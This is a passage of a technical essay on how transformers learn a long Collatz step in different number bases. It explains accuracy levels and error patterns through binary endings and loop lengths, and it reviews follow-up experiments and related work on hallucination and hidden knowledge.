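| 9 | 1001 | 99.9% |
| 11 | 1011 | 96.6% |
| 7 | 0111 | 0.9% |
| 3, 5, 13, 15 | 0011, 0101, 1101, 1111 | below 0.1% |

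The average over the eight classes is 37.2%, which accounts for the model's overall accuracy of 37.3%. The first two rows together cover the ending 001, where k = k' = 1. For the ending 1011, k = 2 and k' = 1. So the base-11 model predicts κ(n) correctly for these two pairs of loop lengths and almost no others.

Models with about 56% accuracy also get inputs ending in 1101 and 00111 right, which belong to the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 1). Models with about 71% accuracy add the endings 00101, 10011 and 101111, for the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Each jump in accuracy occurs when a model begins to get one or more new pairs right.

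### One binary digit at a time

Charton and Narayanan say that models learn the pairs in increasing order of k + k'. This is roughly true, but it doesn't explain why the base-11 model gets (2, 1) right and (1, 2) wrong, or why (3, 1) comes before (2, 2) and (1, 3). In each case, the pairs have the same sum and are equally common.

Their discussion section contains a better description, in which a model sorts its inputs by one more binary digit at each level. For each ending that it can distinguish, it uses the most common pair of loop lengths:

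| Binary digits used | Loop lengths (k, k') used for each ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1: (1, 1) |
| 2 | 01: (1, 1); 11: (2, 1) |
| 3 | 001: (1, 1); 101: (1, 2); 011: (2, 1); 111: (3, 1) |
| 4 | 001: (1, 1); 1101: (1, 2); 0101: (1, 3); 1011: (2, 1); 0011: (2, 2); 0111: (3, 1); 1111: (4, 1) |

(The paper prints some wrong loop lengths beside its version of this list. It labels the ending 011 with k ≥ 3, for example, although a number with this ending has k = 2.)

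A model at the first level treats every input as if k = k' = 1, since every odd number ends in 1. At the second level it separates inputs ending in 01 from those ending in 11, and uses (2, 1) for all inputs that end in 11. At the third level both groups split again. At the fourth level every group splits except 001, because that ending already determines both loop lengths.

This explains why models learn (2, 1) before (1, 2). The last two binary digits are enough to separate k = 1 from larger k, and (2, 1) is the most common pair among numbers that end in 11. A model needs a third digit to separate (1, 2) from (1, 1). The base-11 model is right on inputs that end in 1011, but it may recognise only the final 11 and use the same loop lengths for inputs that end in 0011, where they are wrong. More generally, models learn the pairs (k, 1) early because k' = 1 is the most common value and they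 predict it by default.

The same description predicts the accuracy levels. Charton and Narayanan calculate each level by adding up the frequencies of the classes that a model gets right. The classes they report also lead to a general formula, which is not in the paper. Suppose a model uses the last s binary digits and always picks the most common pair. There are $2^{s-1}$ equally common odd endings of s digits, and all but s of them determine both loop lengths.

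The s unsettled endings are the last s digits of $S_1$, $S_2$ and so on up to $S_{s-1}$, together with the ending that consists only of 1s. For each of the first s − 1, the most common case is that the next digit breaks the agreement, so the model is wrong half the time. For the ending of all 1s, the best choice is (s, 1), which requires the next two digits to have particular values, so the model is wrong three quarters of the time. The total error rate is

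$$\frac{1}{2^{s-1}} \left( \frac{s-1}{2} + \frac{3}{4} \right) = \frac{2s+1}{2^{s+1}},$$

and the accuracy is

$$A(s) = 1 - \frac{2s+1}{2^{s+1}}.$$

The table compares this formula with one measured model at each level:

| Binary digits used (s) | Newly correct pairs (k, k') | Accuracy from the formula | Base | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 25% | 3 | 24.8% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 | 37.3% |
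| 3 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25% | 29 | 55.6% |
| 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% | 27 | 71.4% |
| 5 | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | 82.8% | 9 | 82.6% |
| 6 | (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2), (6, 1) | 89.8% | 33 | 88.6% |

(The paper gives the fourth level as 71.825%, but the frequencies of its seven pairs add up to 71.875%.)

Of the 28 odd-base models, 26 are within two percentage points of one of these levels. Most are slightly below it, as expected if a model gets 96% or 97% of its newest class right instead of all of it. The other two are base 43, at 59.4%, and base 57, at 65.3%. Both fall between the third and fourth levels, which differ by three pairs, so these models had probably learned part of the next step when training stopped. Charton and Narayanan report that some learning curves show such intermediate steps, and Charton's slides list the ending 1101 as a separate step, at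 50%.

Accuracy alone would be weak evidence for the description, because one can choose s separately for each model. But s also determines exactly which pairs a model gets right. With five binary digits, the base 9 model should be right for k' up to 4 when k = 1, up to 3 when k = 2, up to 2 when k = 3, and only for k' = 1 when k is 4 or 5. Charton and Narayanan found exactly these limits in the model's predictions. The limits for base 27 match four binary digits in the same way.

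Models that use the same base can also be at different levels. The paper includes a second set of accuracies for the same training distribution, from other runs or another stage of training. In this set, the base-7 model scores 36.9% instead of 70.2%, the base-15 model 71.2% instead of 82.0%, and the base-55 model 37.6% instead of 55.7%. These accuracies are one or two levels lower, but still close to values in the table. The base seems to affect how quickly a model moves through the levels, but not the accuracy at each level.

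### Where the description stops working

Some even-base models fit the formula too. The base-38 model, with about 83% accuracy, correctly predicts inputs with k' = 1 up to k = 5, and the base-26 model, with 89% accuracy, does so up to k = 6. These are the limits for five and six binary digits, respectively.

The formula does not fit the best models. The base-32 model made 265 errors on 100,000 test inputs, close to the 305 that the formula gives for 12 binary digits. But under the formula, about 195 of the 305 errors would be on inputs with k of 8 or less, where the halvings go on for too long, and the model made only 14 errors on such inputs. It handles long runs of halvings well and fails mainly when k is 9 or more. Each base-32 digit stands for exactly five binary digits, so a model can presumably compare long endings without learning them one binary digit at a time.

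Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained probes to recover the last four binary digits of n from the encoder of a related model, which predicts a single Collatz step in base 8. All four probes were highly accurate after about 2,000 training steps, and the ones for the last digits improved slightly earlier. This is some evidence for the order seen in the long Collatz step, but base 8 is an easy case because the last digit of the input already contains three of the four binary digits. Similar probes in an odd base, where the order is much harder to explain, would be a stronger test.

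## How loop lengths explain the Collatz errors

The base-27 Collatz model is wrong on 28.6% of its test inputs. To study the models' errors, Charton and Narayanan ran each model on 100,000 new inputs and divided every prediction p by the correct value t. In most models, the ratios p/t fall on or very near a few values: 2, 4, 8 and higher powers of 2, and products of powers of 2 with 2/3, 4/9 and so on. Random errors would spread the ratios over a wide range.

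The formula for the long Collatz step suggests where these values come from. In terms of n and the two loop lengths, it is

$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k (n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

The result is twice the correct value if k' is too small by one, and about two thirds of the correct value if k is too small by one. The ratios therefore suggest that the models do the right kind of calculation with the wrong loop lengths.

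### The rule

Write $\kappa_{i,j}(n)$ for the result of using i up-steps and j halvings in this formula, whatever the true loop lengths of n. For a given model, let $k_{\max}$ be the largest k for which it gets inputs with k' = 1 right, and let $\ell_k$ be the largest k' that it gets right for a given k. Charton and Narayanan's rule is then

$$p \approx \begin{cases} \kappa_{k,\,\min(k',\,\ell_k)}(n) & \text{if } k \le k_{\max}, \\ \kappa_{k_{\max},\,1}(n) & \text{if } k > k_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

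If k is within the model's range, the model uses the right k and either the true k' or the largest k' it has learned for that k, whichever is smaller. If k is out of range, it uses $k_{\max}$ and a single halving. The correct answers alone determine all the limits, and the rule then predicts the wrong answers, much as the learned prime powers predict a GCD model's errors.

The base-27 model has these limits:

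| True k | Values of k' it gets right | Loop lengths it uses for larger k' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | 1, 2 | (2, 2) |
| 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 5 or more | none | (4, 1) for every k' |

(A later passage in the paper gives $k_{\max}$ as 3 for this model, but its list of learned pairs includes k = 4.)

For n = 213, one up-step leads to the apex, 320, and six halvings lead from there to 5, so k = 1, k' = 6 and κ(213) = 5. The base-27 model has learned k' only up to 3 for k = 1. Under the rule, it halves 320 three times and predicts 40, eight times the correct value.

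For n = 63, six up-steps lead to 728 and three halvings to 91, so k = 6 and k' = 3. This k is out of range, and the rule gives four up-steps and one halving instead. The up-steps lead from 63 through 95, 143 and 215 to 323, and half of 323 is 161.5. The model can't output a fraction, so its answer should be a whole number close to 161.5. That is about 1.77 times the correct value, close to $(2/3)^2 \cdot 2^2$, because the rule's k and k' are each too small by two.

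Numbers this small are only illustrations, because a run of 300 million training examples has about a 6% chance of containing even one number up to 213, and a real model might answer differently for them. But 256,000,000,213 has the same last eight binary digits as 213 and therefore the same loop lengths. Its correct value is 6,000,000,005, and the base-27 model should answer 48,000,000,040.

### How the wrong answers change with training

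A model that uses the last s binary digits has $k_{\max} = s$, and its limits are $\ell_k = s - k$ for k below s and $\ell_s = 1$. One can therefore calculate what the rule predicts at each stage of learning:

| Binary digits used | Answer for 213 (correct: 5) | Answer for 63 (correct: 91) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 160 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 161.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 242.5 |
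| 6 | 10 | 364 |
| 7 | 5 | 364 |
| 8 | 5 | 182 |
| 9 | 5 | 91 |

For 213, each new digit from the third onwards halves the answer until it is right. For 63, the answer rises past the correct value to four times that value, then comes back down. A model that has learned more can therefore give a worse approximation for a particular input, so the size of an error is a poor guide to how close a model is to getting that input right.

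### Power-of-two errors in odd bases

The correct output is always odd, but 25,082 of the base-27 model's 100,000 predictions were even. These made up 88% of its errors, whereas choosing parity at random would produce even numbers only half the time.

The rule explains the surplus. When a model with an odd base underestimates k', it usually outputs the correct value multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two, so its output is even. In base 27, 99.9% of these errors occur on inputs where the rule predicts them, and 99% of the model's predictions for those inputs are errors of this type.

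In 26 of the 28 odd bases, exact power-of-two errors account for between 66% and 80% of all errors. The exceptions are base 11, with 59%, and base 3, with 33%. These low figures might look like failures of the rule, but the rule predicts them. With s binary digits, the share of inputs that have k within range and k' out of range is

$$\frac{s-1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{2^{s+1}} = \frac{2s-1}{2^{s+1}}.$$

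The first term covers the values of k below s, each of which contributes $2^{-k} \cdot 2^{-(s-k)} = 2^{-s}$, and the second covers k = s. Since the total error rate is $(2s+1)/2^{s+1}$, power-of-two errors should make up $(2s-1)/(2s+1)$ of all errors. The paper does not give this formula, but its measurements follow it closely:

| Binary digits used | Base | Share of all predictions: rule | Measured | Share of errors: rule | Measured |
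|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25.0% | 24.9% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 11 | 37.5% | 37.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 29 | 31.3% | 31.0% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 27 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 14.1% | 13.8% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| 6 | 33 | 8.6% | 8.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |

The base-3 model has learned only k = 1, so most of its errors come from inputs with larger k. Only base 33 fits poorly in the last column. Its model makes other kinds of error on 3.4% of inputs, while the rule allows 1.6%.

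The rule also accounts for the share of even predictions in base 27. For k above $k_{\max}$, the number is still odd when the up-steps stop, so halving it always leaves a fraction of one half. Rounding up or down should give an even number about half the time, and Charton and Narayanan found that about half of these predictions are even. Inputs with k above 4 make up 6.25% of the total. Adding half of that to the 21.9% from power-of-two errors gives an expected share of 25.0%, close to the measured 25.1%.

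### Odd answers in even bases

In an even base, every answer in the training data ends in an odd digit, and the models learn this pattern well. The base-38 model gave the most even answers of any even-base model, at only 843 in 100,000.

When k' is too small, the rule gives an even result, but the models usually output a nearby odd number instead. If the base-26 model uses six binary digits, as its accuracy suggests, it should use k' = 5 for 256,000,000,213 and arrive at 12,000,000,010, twice the correct value. Its answer will probably be a neighbouring odd number, such as 12,000,000,011.

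Charton and Narayanan count a prediction as a near miss of a power of two if the discrepancy is below 0.1% of the prediction. Another common error is an answer that stops one digit early, which divides it by roughly B. The shares of all errors in three bases are:

| Type of error | Base 22 | Base 26 | Base 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a power of two times the correct value | 64% | 56% | 67% |
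| Similar, but one digit short | 16% | 22% | 10% |
| Similar, but two digits short | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Exact power-of-two errors are rare here, at 328 of 10,675 errors in base 26 and 561 of 16,808 in base 38.

In base 26, 80% of the near misses are off by 1, 13 or 169, the first three powers of half the base. In base 38, the corresponding numbers are 1, 19 and 361. Halving in an even base may explain the 13. When a number in base 26 is halved, an odd digit adds 13 to half of the digit on its right, and since 13 is odd, this changes the parity of the result. Getting one such carry wrong would turn an even last digit into an odd one. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why this error would occur rather than an error of 1.

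Multiples become half as common with each further factor of 2, because among inputs whose k' exceeds the model's limit, half exceed it by one, a quarter by two, and so on.

### When the first loop is too long

Charton and Narayanan remove the near misses and power-of-two errors and call the remaining errors hard errors. Nearly all hard errors occur on inputs with $k$ above $k_{\max}$.

The base-26 model, for which $k_{\max}$ is 6, got all 1,545 test inputs with k above 6 wrong. It came close to the correct value on 36 and close to a power of two times that value on another 36. The other 1,473 are hard errors. In 82% of these, the model answered as if k = 6 and k' = 1, sometimes with a digit missing. Smaller groups fit other loop lengths, including 66 cases with k = 7 and k' = 1 and 13 with k = 8 and k' = 1. Those two groups suggest the model had begun to recognise longer first loops before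 it could handle them reliably.

The pair $(k_{\max}, 1)$ fits 86% of hard errors in base 38, 90% in base 19 and 92% in base 27. This is stronger evidence than the clustering of ratios alone, because the pair allows only one approximate answer for each input. The possible ratios include many products of powers of 2 and 2/3, some divided by the base, so a few unrelated errors could match one by chance.

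### Errors in the best bases

The models in bases 24 and 32 make so few errors that they need separate treatment. The base-24 model made 243 errors on 100,000 inputs, and 210 of them had k of 8 or more. It got 43% of the inputs with k = 10 right and none with k of 11 or more. (The paper also gives a breakdown by k' that it assigns to k = 9. The model was right on 41 of 55 inputs with k' = 1 and 5 of 31 with k' = 2, but on none with larger k'. These counts fit k = 10 much better, since 46 correct answers are 43% of about 107 inputs, and a test set of this size should contain about 98 inputs with k = 10 and twice as many with k = 9.)

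The errors occur where the learning order would suggest, but the wrong answers do not follow the rule. In base 24, 93% of the wrong answers are within 3% of the correct value, 84% within 1% and 46% within 0.1%. In base 32, 93% are within 1%. Misjudging the loop lengths could hardly produce such small differences. A wrong k' alone changes the answer by a factor of at least 2, and if k is wrong by up to 11 steps, no choice of k' brings the answer within 5% of the correct value.

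One example in base 24, with the digits written as ordinary numbers, is:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1 |
| Prediction | 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 8, 8, 2, 20, 1 |

The first five digits and the last three are right. The predicted and correct values are both about 13 trillion and differ by one part in nine million. Working backwards from the correct value gives k' = 1 and k = 9 or 10, so the model must have multiplied by nearly the right power of 3/2 and got two middle digits wrong.

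Most errors are not this close. The base-24 model's wrong answers have 9.4 digits on average, and 4.5 of those match the correct value, including about two at each end. In most of the best bases, wrong answers share on average slightly under or over half their digits with the correct ones, though Charton describes the share as more than half.

When the best models make errors, therefore, they usually have the correct loop lengths but get the arithmetic wrong. In other bases, the errors come from wrong loop lengths, and the arithmetic is accurate.

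### How much the rule covers

Charton and Narayanan give several figures for the success of their explanation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 99% | Predictions, right and wrong, that follow the rule when k is at most $k_{\max}$ |
| 85% to 95% | Predictions that follow the rule when k is above $k_{\max}$ |
| Over 90% | Errors in which the model calculates correctly but with the wrong loop lengths |
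| 97% on average | Errors that fit any of the patterns in the analysis |

The average of 97% is plausible for a typical odd base. In base 19, exact power-of-two errors make up 70.2% of all errors, and 90% of the remaining 29.8% fit $(k_{\max}, 1)$, for a total of 97.0%. A similar calculation for base 26 gives about 95%.

Charton says the figure of over 90% holds for "all bases, throughout training", which is too broad. In base 24, at least 93% of the errors are nearly the right size, so they cannot be the loop-length errors the rule describes.

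The rule predicts every digit of the wrong answer for power-of-two errors in odd bases, but only an approximate value for hard errors and most errors in even bases. Nobody has published a rule for the rounding in those cases.

Even an approximate prediction of the wrong answer is unusual. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), for example, proposes a formula with a few parameters for how the accuracy of language models changes with the complexity of a task, and tests it on eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula can estimate how often a model will fail on a given type of problem, but not which wrong answer it will give.

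### Whether the models hallucinate

Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models never hallucinate random solutions. Charton had made a similar claim in *What is my math transformer doing?* about models trained on matrix problems, whose wrong answers remained "roughly right".

If hallucination means a random or irrelevant answer, the Collatz results support the claim well. A model's known limits explain all but a few of its errors, and even when the best models get digits wrong for unexplained reasons, the numbers they predict are about the right size.

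However, researchers do not agree on that definition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it should mean an incorrect answer given without expressing uncertainty. A Collatz model can output only digits, so it cannot express uncertainty in its answer. Under the second definition, all its errors are hallucinations, including its answer of 40 for 213.

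Kim and colleagues further divide such errors by testing whether rewording the prompt, changing the instruction or sampling the output differently produces the right answer. If one does, the model has access to the relevant knowledge. Most of these tests can't be applied to Collatz models, because an integer has only one standard representation in a given base and the models take no instructions. One could still sample several answers and check whether any is correct, but Charton and Narayanan analyse a single prediction per input.

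It is also uncertain why the models make no random errors. In *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, a set of slides on the Collatz work, Charton calls this "a consequence of supervised learning". The paper argues more fully that language models learn which statements are plausible, which is a poor guide to truth in mathematics, whereas supervised models train only on true statements.

True training data cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model can produce false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Their main example is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after training on that text. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different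 wrong dates.

The base-1000 GCD model trained on balanced outcomes supports the same conclusion. All its training examples were correct, yet no known rule predicts which of its 18 answers it will give for a pair with GCD 1.

The structure of the task probably matters more. A Collatz model learns one function, its test inputs come from the same distribution as its training inputs, and a few simple formulas cover most cases. When it can't identify the right formula, the most common one is a good default, but a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know has no comparable default. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors made by models too simple for the pattern they must learn, and the Collatz errors resemble these much more than they resemble invented birthdays.

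Predictable errors help a researcher work out when to distrust a model. For an ordinary user, 48,000,000,040 is no more useful than a random number if the correct value is 6,000,000,005. Systematic errors can also be harder to catch than random ones. The base-15 and base-17 models both use five binary digits, so the rule gives them the same wrong answer whenever k is in range and k' is not (about 14% of inputs). Comparing the two models' answers would not reveal these errors, though it would reveal random ones.

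### Whether the models know more than they tell

The paper's title, *Transformers know more than they can tell*, refers to errors that contain part of the correct calculation. This is easy to demonstrate in odd bases. κ(n) is always odd, so anyone can correct an exact power-of-two error by halving the answer until it is odd, without knowing k, k' or the correct value. For 213, this changes the answer from 40 to 5. Correct answers are already odd, so the procedure leaves them unchanged.

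Adding the published shares of right answers and power-of-two errors shows how much this would help:

| Base | Accuracy | Accuracy after halving even answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.8% | 49.7% |
| 11 | 37.3% | 74.5% |
| 19 | 55.9% | 86.8% |
| 27 | 71.4% | 93.0% |

The base-11 model gives few exact answers, but it gets the first loop right for three quarters of its inputs. About half of those answers are wrong only because the model stops the second loop too soon. Finishing the second loop does not correct the errors in even bases, where the model has already replaced the even result with a nearby odd number.

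This supports the claim that accuracy understates what the models have learned, but the extra information is visible in their answers. The models have not learned to finish the second loop, so a separate program has to do it. Charton goes further and suggests that the models have tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and that the vectors inside the network hold more information than the decoded answer.

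The error analysis does not test that claim, which is about the model's internals. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge to attribute knowledge to language models. Under this definition, tacit knowledge depends on the causal structure behind a system's behaviour, so correct or nearly correct answers are not enough to show it.

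*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more accurately than any score based on its output probabilities. Across three language models and about 1,700 factual questions, the internal score did better by a relative average of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Charton and Narayanan did not run a similar test for the Collatz task, which would compare how well the two kinds of score separate κ(n) from values such as 2κ(n).

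Results from other arithmetic models make it plausible that the model encodes information its outputs don't reflect. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct answer to an arithmetic problem from a language model's activations even when its output was wrong. In the single-step Collatz task, Gomezjurado Gonzalez's probe for the last binary digit was already 99.7% accurate when only 38% of the model's outputs were right.

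Gomezjurado Gonzalez then froze a fully trained encoder, reset the decoder to its state at step 2,000 and trained the decoder again from there. Accuracy reached 97.6%, compared with 86.1% when both halves trained together from the start for the same number of steps. So in that task, the decoder was slow to use information already present in the encoder. It is unknown whether the same is true of the long step. A model that answers 40 for 213 might represent k' = 6 internally but fail to use it, or it might represent only that k' is at least 3.

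## Experiments that test how Collatz models find the loop lengths

The base-27 Collatz model treats its inputs differently depending on their last four binary digits. But it never receives those binary digits, and in an odd base each of them depends on every digit of the input. Charton and Narayanan ran four more experiments to find out how models do this. For each, they trained new models from scratch, either on a different task or on data in which long loops were more common.

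### Predicting only the apex

The long Collatz step runs two loops in succession, which might be why models learn it in jumps. To test this, Charton and Narayanan removed the second loop and trained new models to predict only the apex, $(3/2)^k(n+1) - 1$, which requires k but not k'. They trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, using 400 million examples.

Accuracy still jumped between levels close to $1 - 1/2^s$ for s = 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on (50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.75%). A model that uses the last s binary digits would be expected to reach these levels. If those digits include a 0, they determine k. If they are all 1s, k is at least s, and the best guess is s because it is the most common value. The model is then right whenever k is at most s, which is true for a share $1 - 1/2^s$ of odd numbers.

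The errors fit this description. The base-13 model, which is 50.5% accurate, outputs (3n + 1)/2 for almost every input, as if k were always 1. The base-21 model, which is about 75% accurate, outputs (9n + 5)/4 whenever k is 2 or more. For n = 7, three up-steps lead through 11 and 17 to the apex, 26, so the base-13 model should output 11 and the base-21 model 17.

One loop is therefore enough to produce the learning pattern. Accuracy was also higher on average than for the full step, even though the accuracies imply that models in at least 19 of the 28 odd bases used fewer binary digits for the apex. Only those in bases 3 and 11 used more. In base 33, for example, an accuracy of 88.6% on the full step corresponds to six digits, while roughly 87.5% on the apex corresponds to three.

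A likely reason is that each further digit soon becomes less useful for the apex. Charton and Narayanan do not make this comparison, but it follows from the formulas for the two sets of levels:

| Additional binary digit | Gain in accuracy, apex | Gain in accuracy, full step |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Third | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 10.9 |
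| Sixth | 1.6 | 7.0 |

For the apex, the third digit matters only if the last two are 11. For the full step, it also matters if they are 01, because it then determines whether k' is 1 or larger.

### Predicting only the loop lengths

The second experiment removed the arithmetic by training new models to predict only k and k' from n. This reduced the task to sorting inputs into a few classes. If the multiplications and divisions had been limiting accuracy, it should have risen.

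In most bases it fell. The table compares the results with one published set of accuracies for the full step:

| Base | Loop lengths only | Full step |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 100% | 97.7% to 99.8% |
| 24 | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 36 | 88.8% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 81.5% | 93.6% |
| 14 | 72% | 93.2% |
| 30 | 56.5% | 93.7% |
| 27 | 25% | 71.8% |
| 33 | 25% | 89.1% |

(For base 30, the paper's text puts accuracy on the full step at 89%, probably from another run.)

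Models do well in power-of-two bases because the binary ending is directly visible in the last few digits. In all 28 odd bases, they stayed at 25%, always predicting k = k' = 1. Between these extremes, the models passed through much the same levels as before, but sometimes learned a group of pairs only partly. For example, in bases 18, 26 and 42, they were right on about 75% of inputs with the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1).

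Charton and Narayanan attribute the odd-base result to the shape of the loss. A model that always answers (1, 1) gets both numbers right for a quarter of inputs and at least one right for three quarters. They suggest that the loss is nearly flat around this guess, so small changes to the weights barely reduce it and training gets stuck. The full step has no comparably easy answer.

This may be part of the reason, but the same guess is just as attractive in even bases, and models in those bases stopped relying on it. The difficulty of finding the binary ending must matter too. Charton gives "More signal?" as another possible reason in his slides on this work.

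Long division suggests what the extra signal might be, though nobody has tested this explanation. When k = k' = 1, κ(n) is (3n + 1)/4. For n = 201, 3n + 1 is 604, which has the digits 22 and 10 in base 27. Dividing 22 by 4 gives 5 with remainder 2. Carrying the remainder to the next digit gives 2 × 27 + 10 = 64, and dividing 64 by 4 gives 16. The answer is therefore 151, which has the digits 5 and 16 in base 27.

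To get the 16 right, a model must somehow account for the remainder of 2. At the end of the division, the remainder is 0 if n ends in 01 in binary and 2 if it ends in 11. Dividing by 4 in an odd base therefore also reveals n's binary ending. Each digit of the correct answer gives the model information about an intermediate remainder, whereas a model trained on loop lengths gets feedback only on the final result.

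The apex results are consistent with this. The apex formula also divides by a power of two, and every odd-base model except the one in base 13 got past the first level.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that someone who wants the loop lengths k and k' may do better to train a model to predict κ(n) and then work them out from its predictions. This is possible because κ(n)/n is close to $3^k/2^{k+k'}$ for large n, and that fraction is different for every pair (k, k').

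### Converting numbers between bases

Perhaps the models first convert their input to binary and then calculate the Collatz step. Odd-base models would do worse because their conversion is harder. If so, a model trained only to convert inputs to binary should succeed at that task.

Charton and Narayanan tried 14 input bases, eight of them odd, with output bases 2, 8, 24 and 32. They trained two models for each combination on 700 million integers up to $10^{12}$. The paper counts 108 models, although two for each of the 56 combinations would make 112. Only eight reached 98% accuracy. Six of these converted base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, and the other two converted base 12 to base 24. The models converting base 4 to base 24 reached 47%, those converting base 36 to base 24 reached 11% and 1%, and all the rest stayed below 0.2%.

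According to the paper, models learn to convert only when one base is a multiple of the other. All the successful combinations meet this condition, but it isn't sufficient. Twelve of the 56 combinations meet it, including base 56 to base 8 and base 3 to base 24, and only four of those twelve reached 98%. Converting from base 4 to the other powers of two is easy because short groups of digits can be translated separately. For instance, three base-4 digits always become two base-8 digits.

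Charton and Narayanan conclude that the experiment refutes their hypothesis. It is evidence against models converting the whole input to binary, but a Collatz model doesn't need the whole binary number, which can have 40 digits. The best odd-base model behaves as if it used the last six digits.

The scoring hides this difference, because a conversion counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that always got the last six binary digits right and guessed the others would score near zero. Even a model that had an independent 85% chance of getting each of 40 digits right would convert only 0.15% of numbers correctly. The paper does not report accuracy digit by digit, so its results don't show whether the failed models had learned the endings. A better test would require only the last four binary digits of a number written in base 27.

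Darade and Thorat's transformers can find individual digits of a number in another base, at least for decimal numbers below 1,000 and bases up to 30. They were almost perfectly accurate on combinations of number and base that did not occur in training, although each number and each base had occurred in other combinations. This task is much easier than finding the last binary digits of a number near a trillion written in base 27, but the result suggests that a model that fails at full conversion may still be able to extract some digits.

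### Making long loops more common

Models learn the most common loop lengths first, so they might fail on large k just because such examples are rare in training. In the GCD task, Charton greatly improved results by making rare cases more common in the training data.

In the fourth experiment, the program first chose k from 1 to 16, either uniformly or log-uniformly, and then drew a number u and set

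$$n = 2^{k+1}u + 2^k - 1,$$

which ends in exactly k 1s in binary. The distribution of k' stayed the same, as did the test set. Each model trained on 600 million examples. The table shows some of the results:

| Base | Natural data | Log-uniform k | Uniform k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| 54 | 90.3% | 97.3% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 87.2% | 49.3% |
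| 33 | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Odd-base models almost completely failed. The two results for base 27 are the highest of any odd base, and most of the others round to zero.

Results in the even bases were mixed. Accuracy rose in 12 bases and fell in 16 with log-uniform k, and rose in six and fell in 22 with uniform k. The paper's summary, that changing the distribution at best leaves performance unchanged, is therefore slightly too strong. In base 24, the change removed nearly all the remaining errors, most of which had involved large k. For a model that already identifies the endings well, the rarity of large k may have been the obstacle. But accuracy fell in base 32, and some differences may be due to chance, since the base-26 model scored 89% in one run on natural data and 83% in another.

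The collapse in odd bases is harder to explain. With uniform k, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 1) and so on up to (16, 1) are equally common, so the model has no obvious default, much like a GCD model trained on balanced data. But the lack of a default can't account for the log-uniform result, where (1, 1) still makes up about 15% of the training examples and is twice as common as any other pair. GCD models benefit from log-uniform GCDs, which have the same two-to-one ratio between the two most common answers.

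One difference is that long first loops become much more common. Inputs with k of 5 or more make up 6% of the natural data, 38% of the log-uniform data and 75% of the uniform data. An odd-base model at an early stage cannot predict the results for these inputs well, and they may obscure the training signal from the easier ones. This is a conjecture, and the paper does not analyse the failed models' outputs.

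The result shows that, at least in odd bases, the order in which models learn the pairs depends on the natural distribution of k as well as on the Collatz function. In *Mathematical Discovery*, Charton lists the relation between data distribution and learning pattern, and whether it can be controlled, as an open problem.

### How odd-base models might find binary endings

Charton lists the success of the odd-base models among "two mysteries" of the project. (The other, the order of the classes, has an answer in the theorem about binary endings.) The last p binary digits of n are its remainder modulo $2^p$, and the usual way to find this from base-B digits is a weighted sum:

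$$n \equiv \sum_i d_i B^i \pmod{2^p}.$$

In base 27, the weights modulo 16 are 1, 11, 9 and 3, and then they repeat. The number 213 has the base-27 digits 7 and 24, so the weighted sum is 24 + 7 × 11 = 101. Both 101 and 213 leave remainder 5 when divided by 16, and 5 is 0101 in binary.

Charton and Narayanan doubt that their models do this, because transformers are known to struggle with such sums. They cite *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024), which Charton co-wrote. In that study, models trained to add 16 random numbers modulo 257 gave answers that were off by at most 0.5% of the modulus in 1.2% of cases, which is no better than guessing.

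But in the same study, the difficulty depended on the training data. When many of the training lists contained extra zeros, accuracy on the same test rose to 99.8%. Saxena and colleagues found that models learned the sums with few nonzero terms first. Similarly, models trained only on strings of 32 binary digits could not tell whether such a string contained an odd number of 1s, but models trained on strings of varied length got every test string right.

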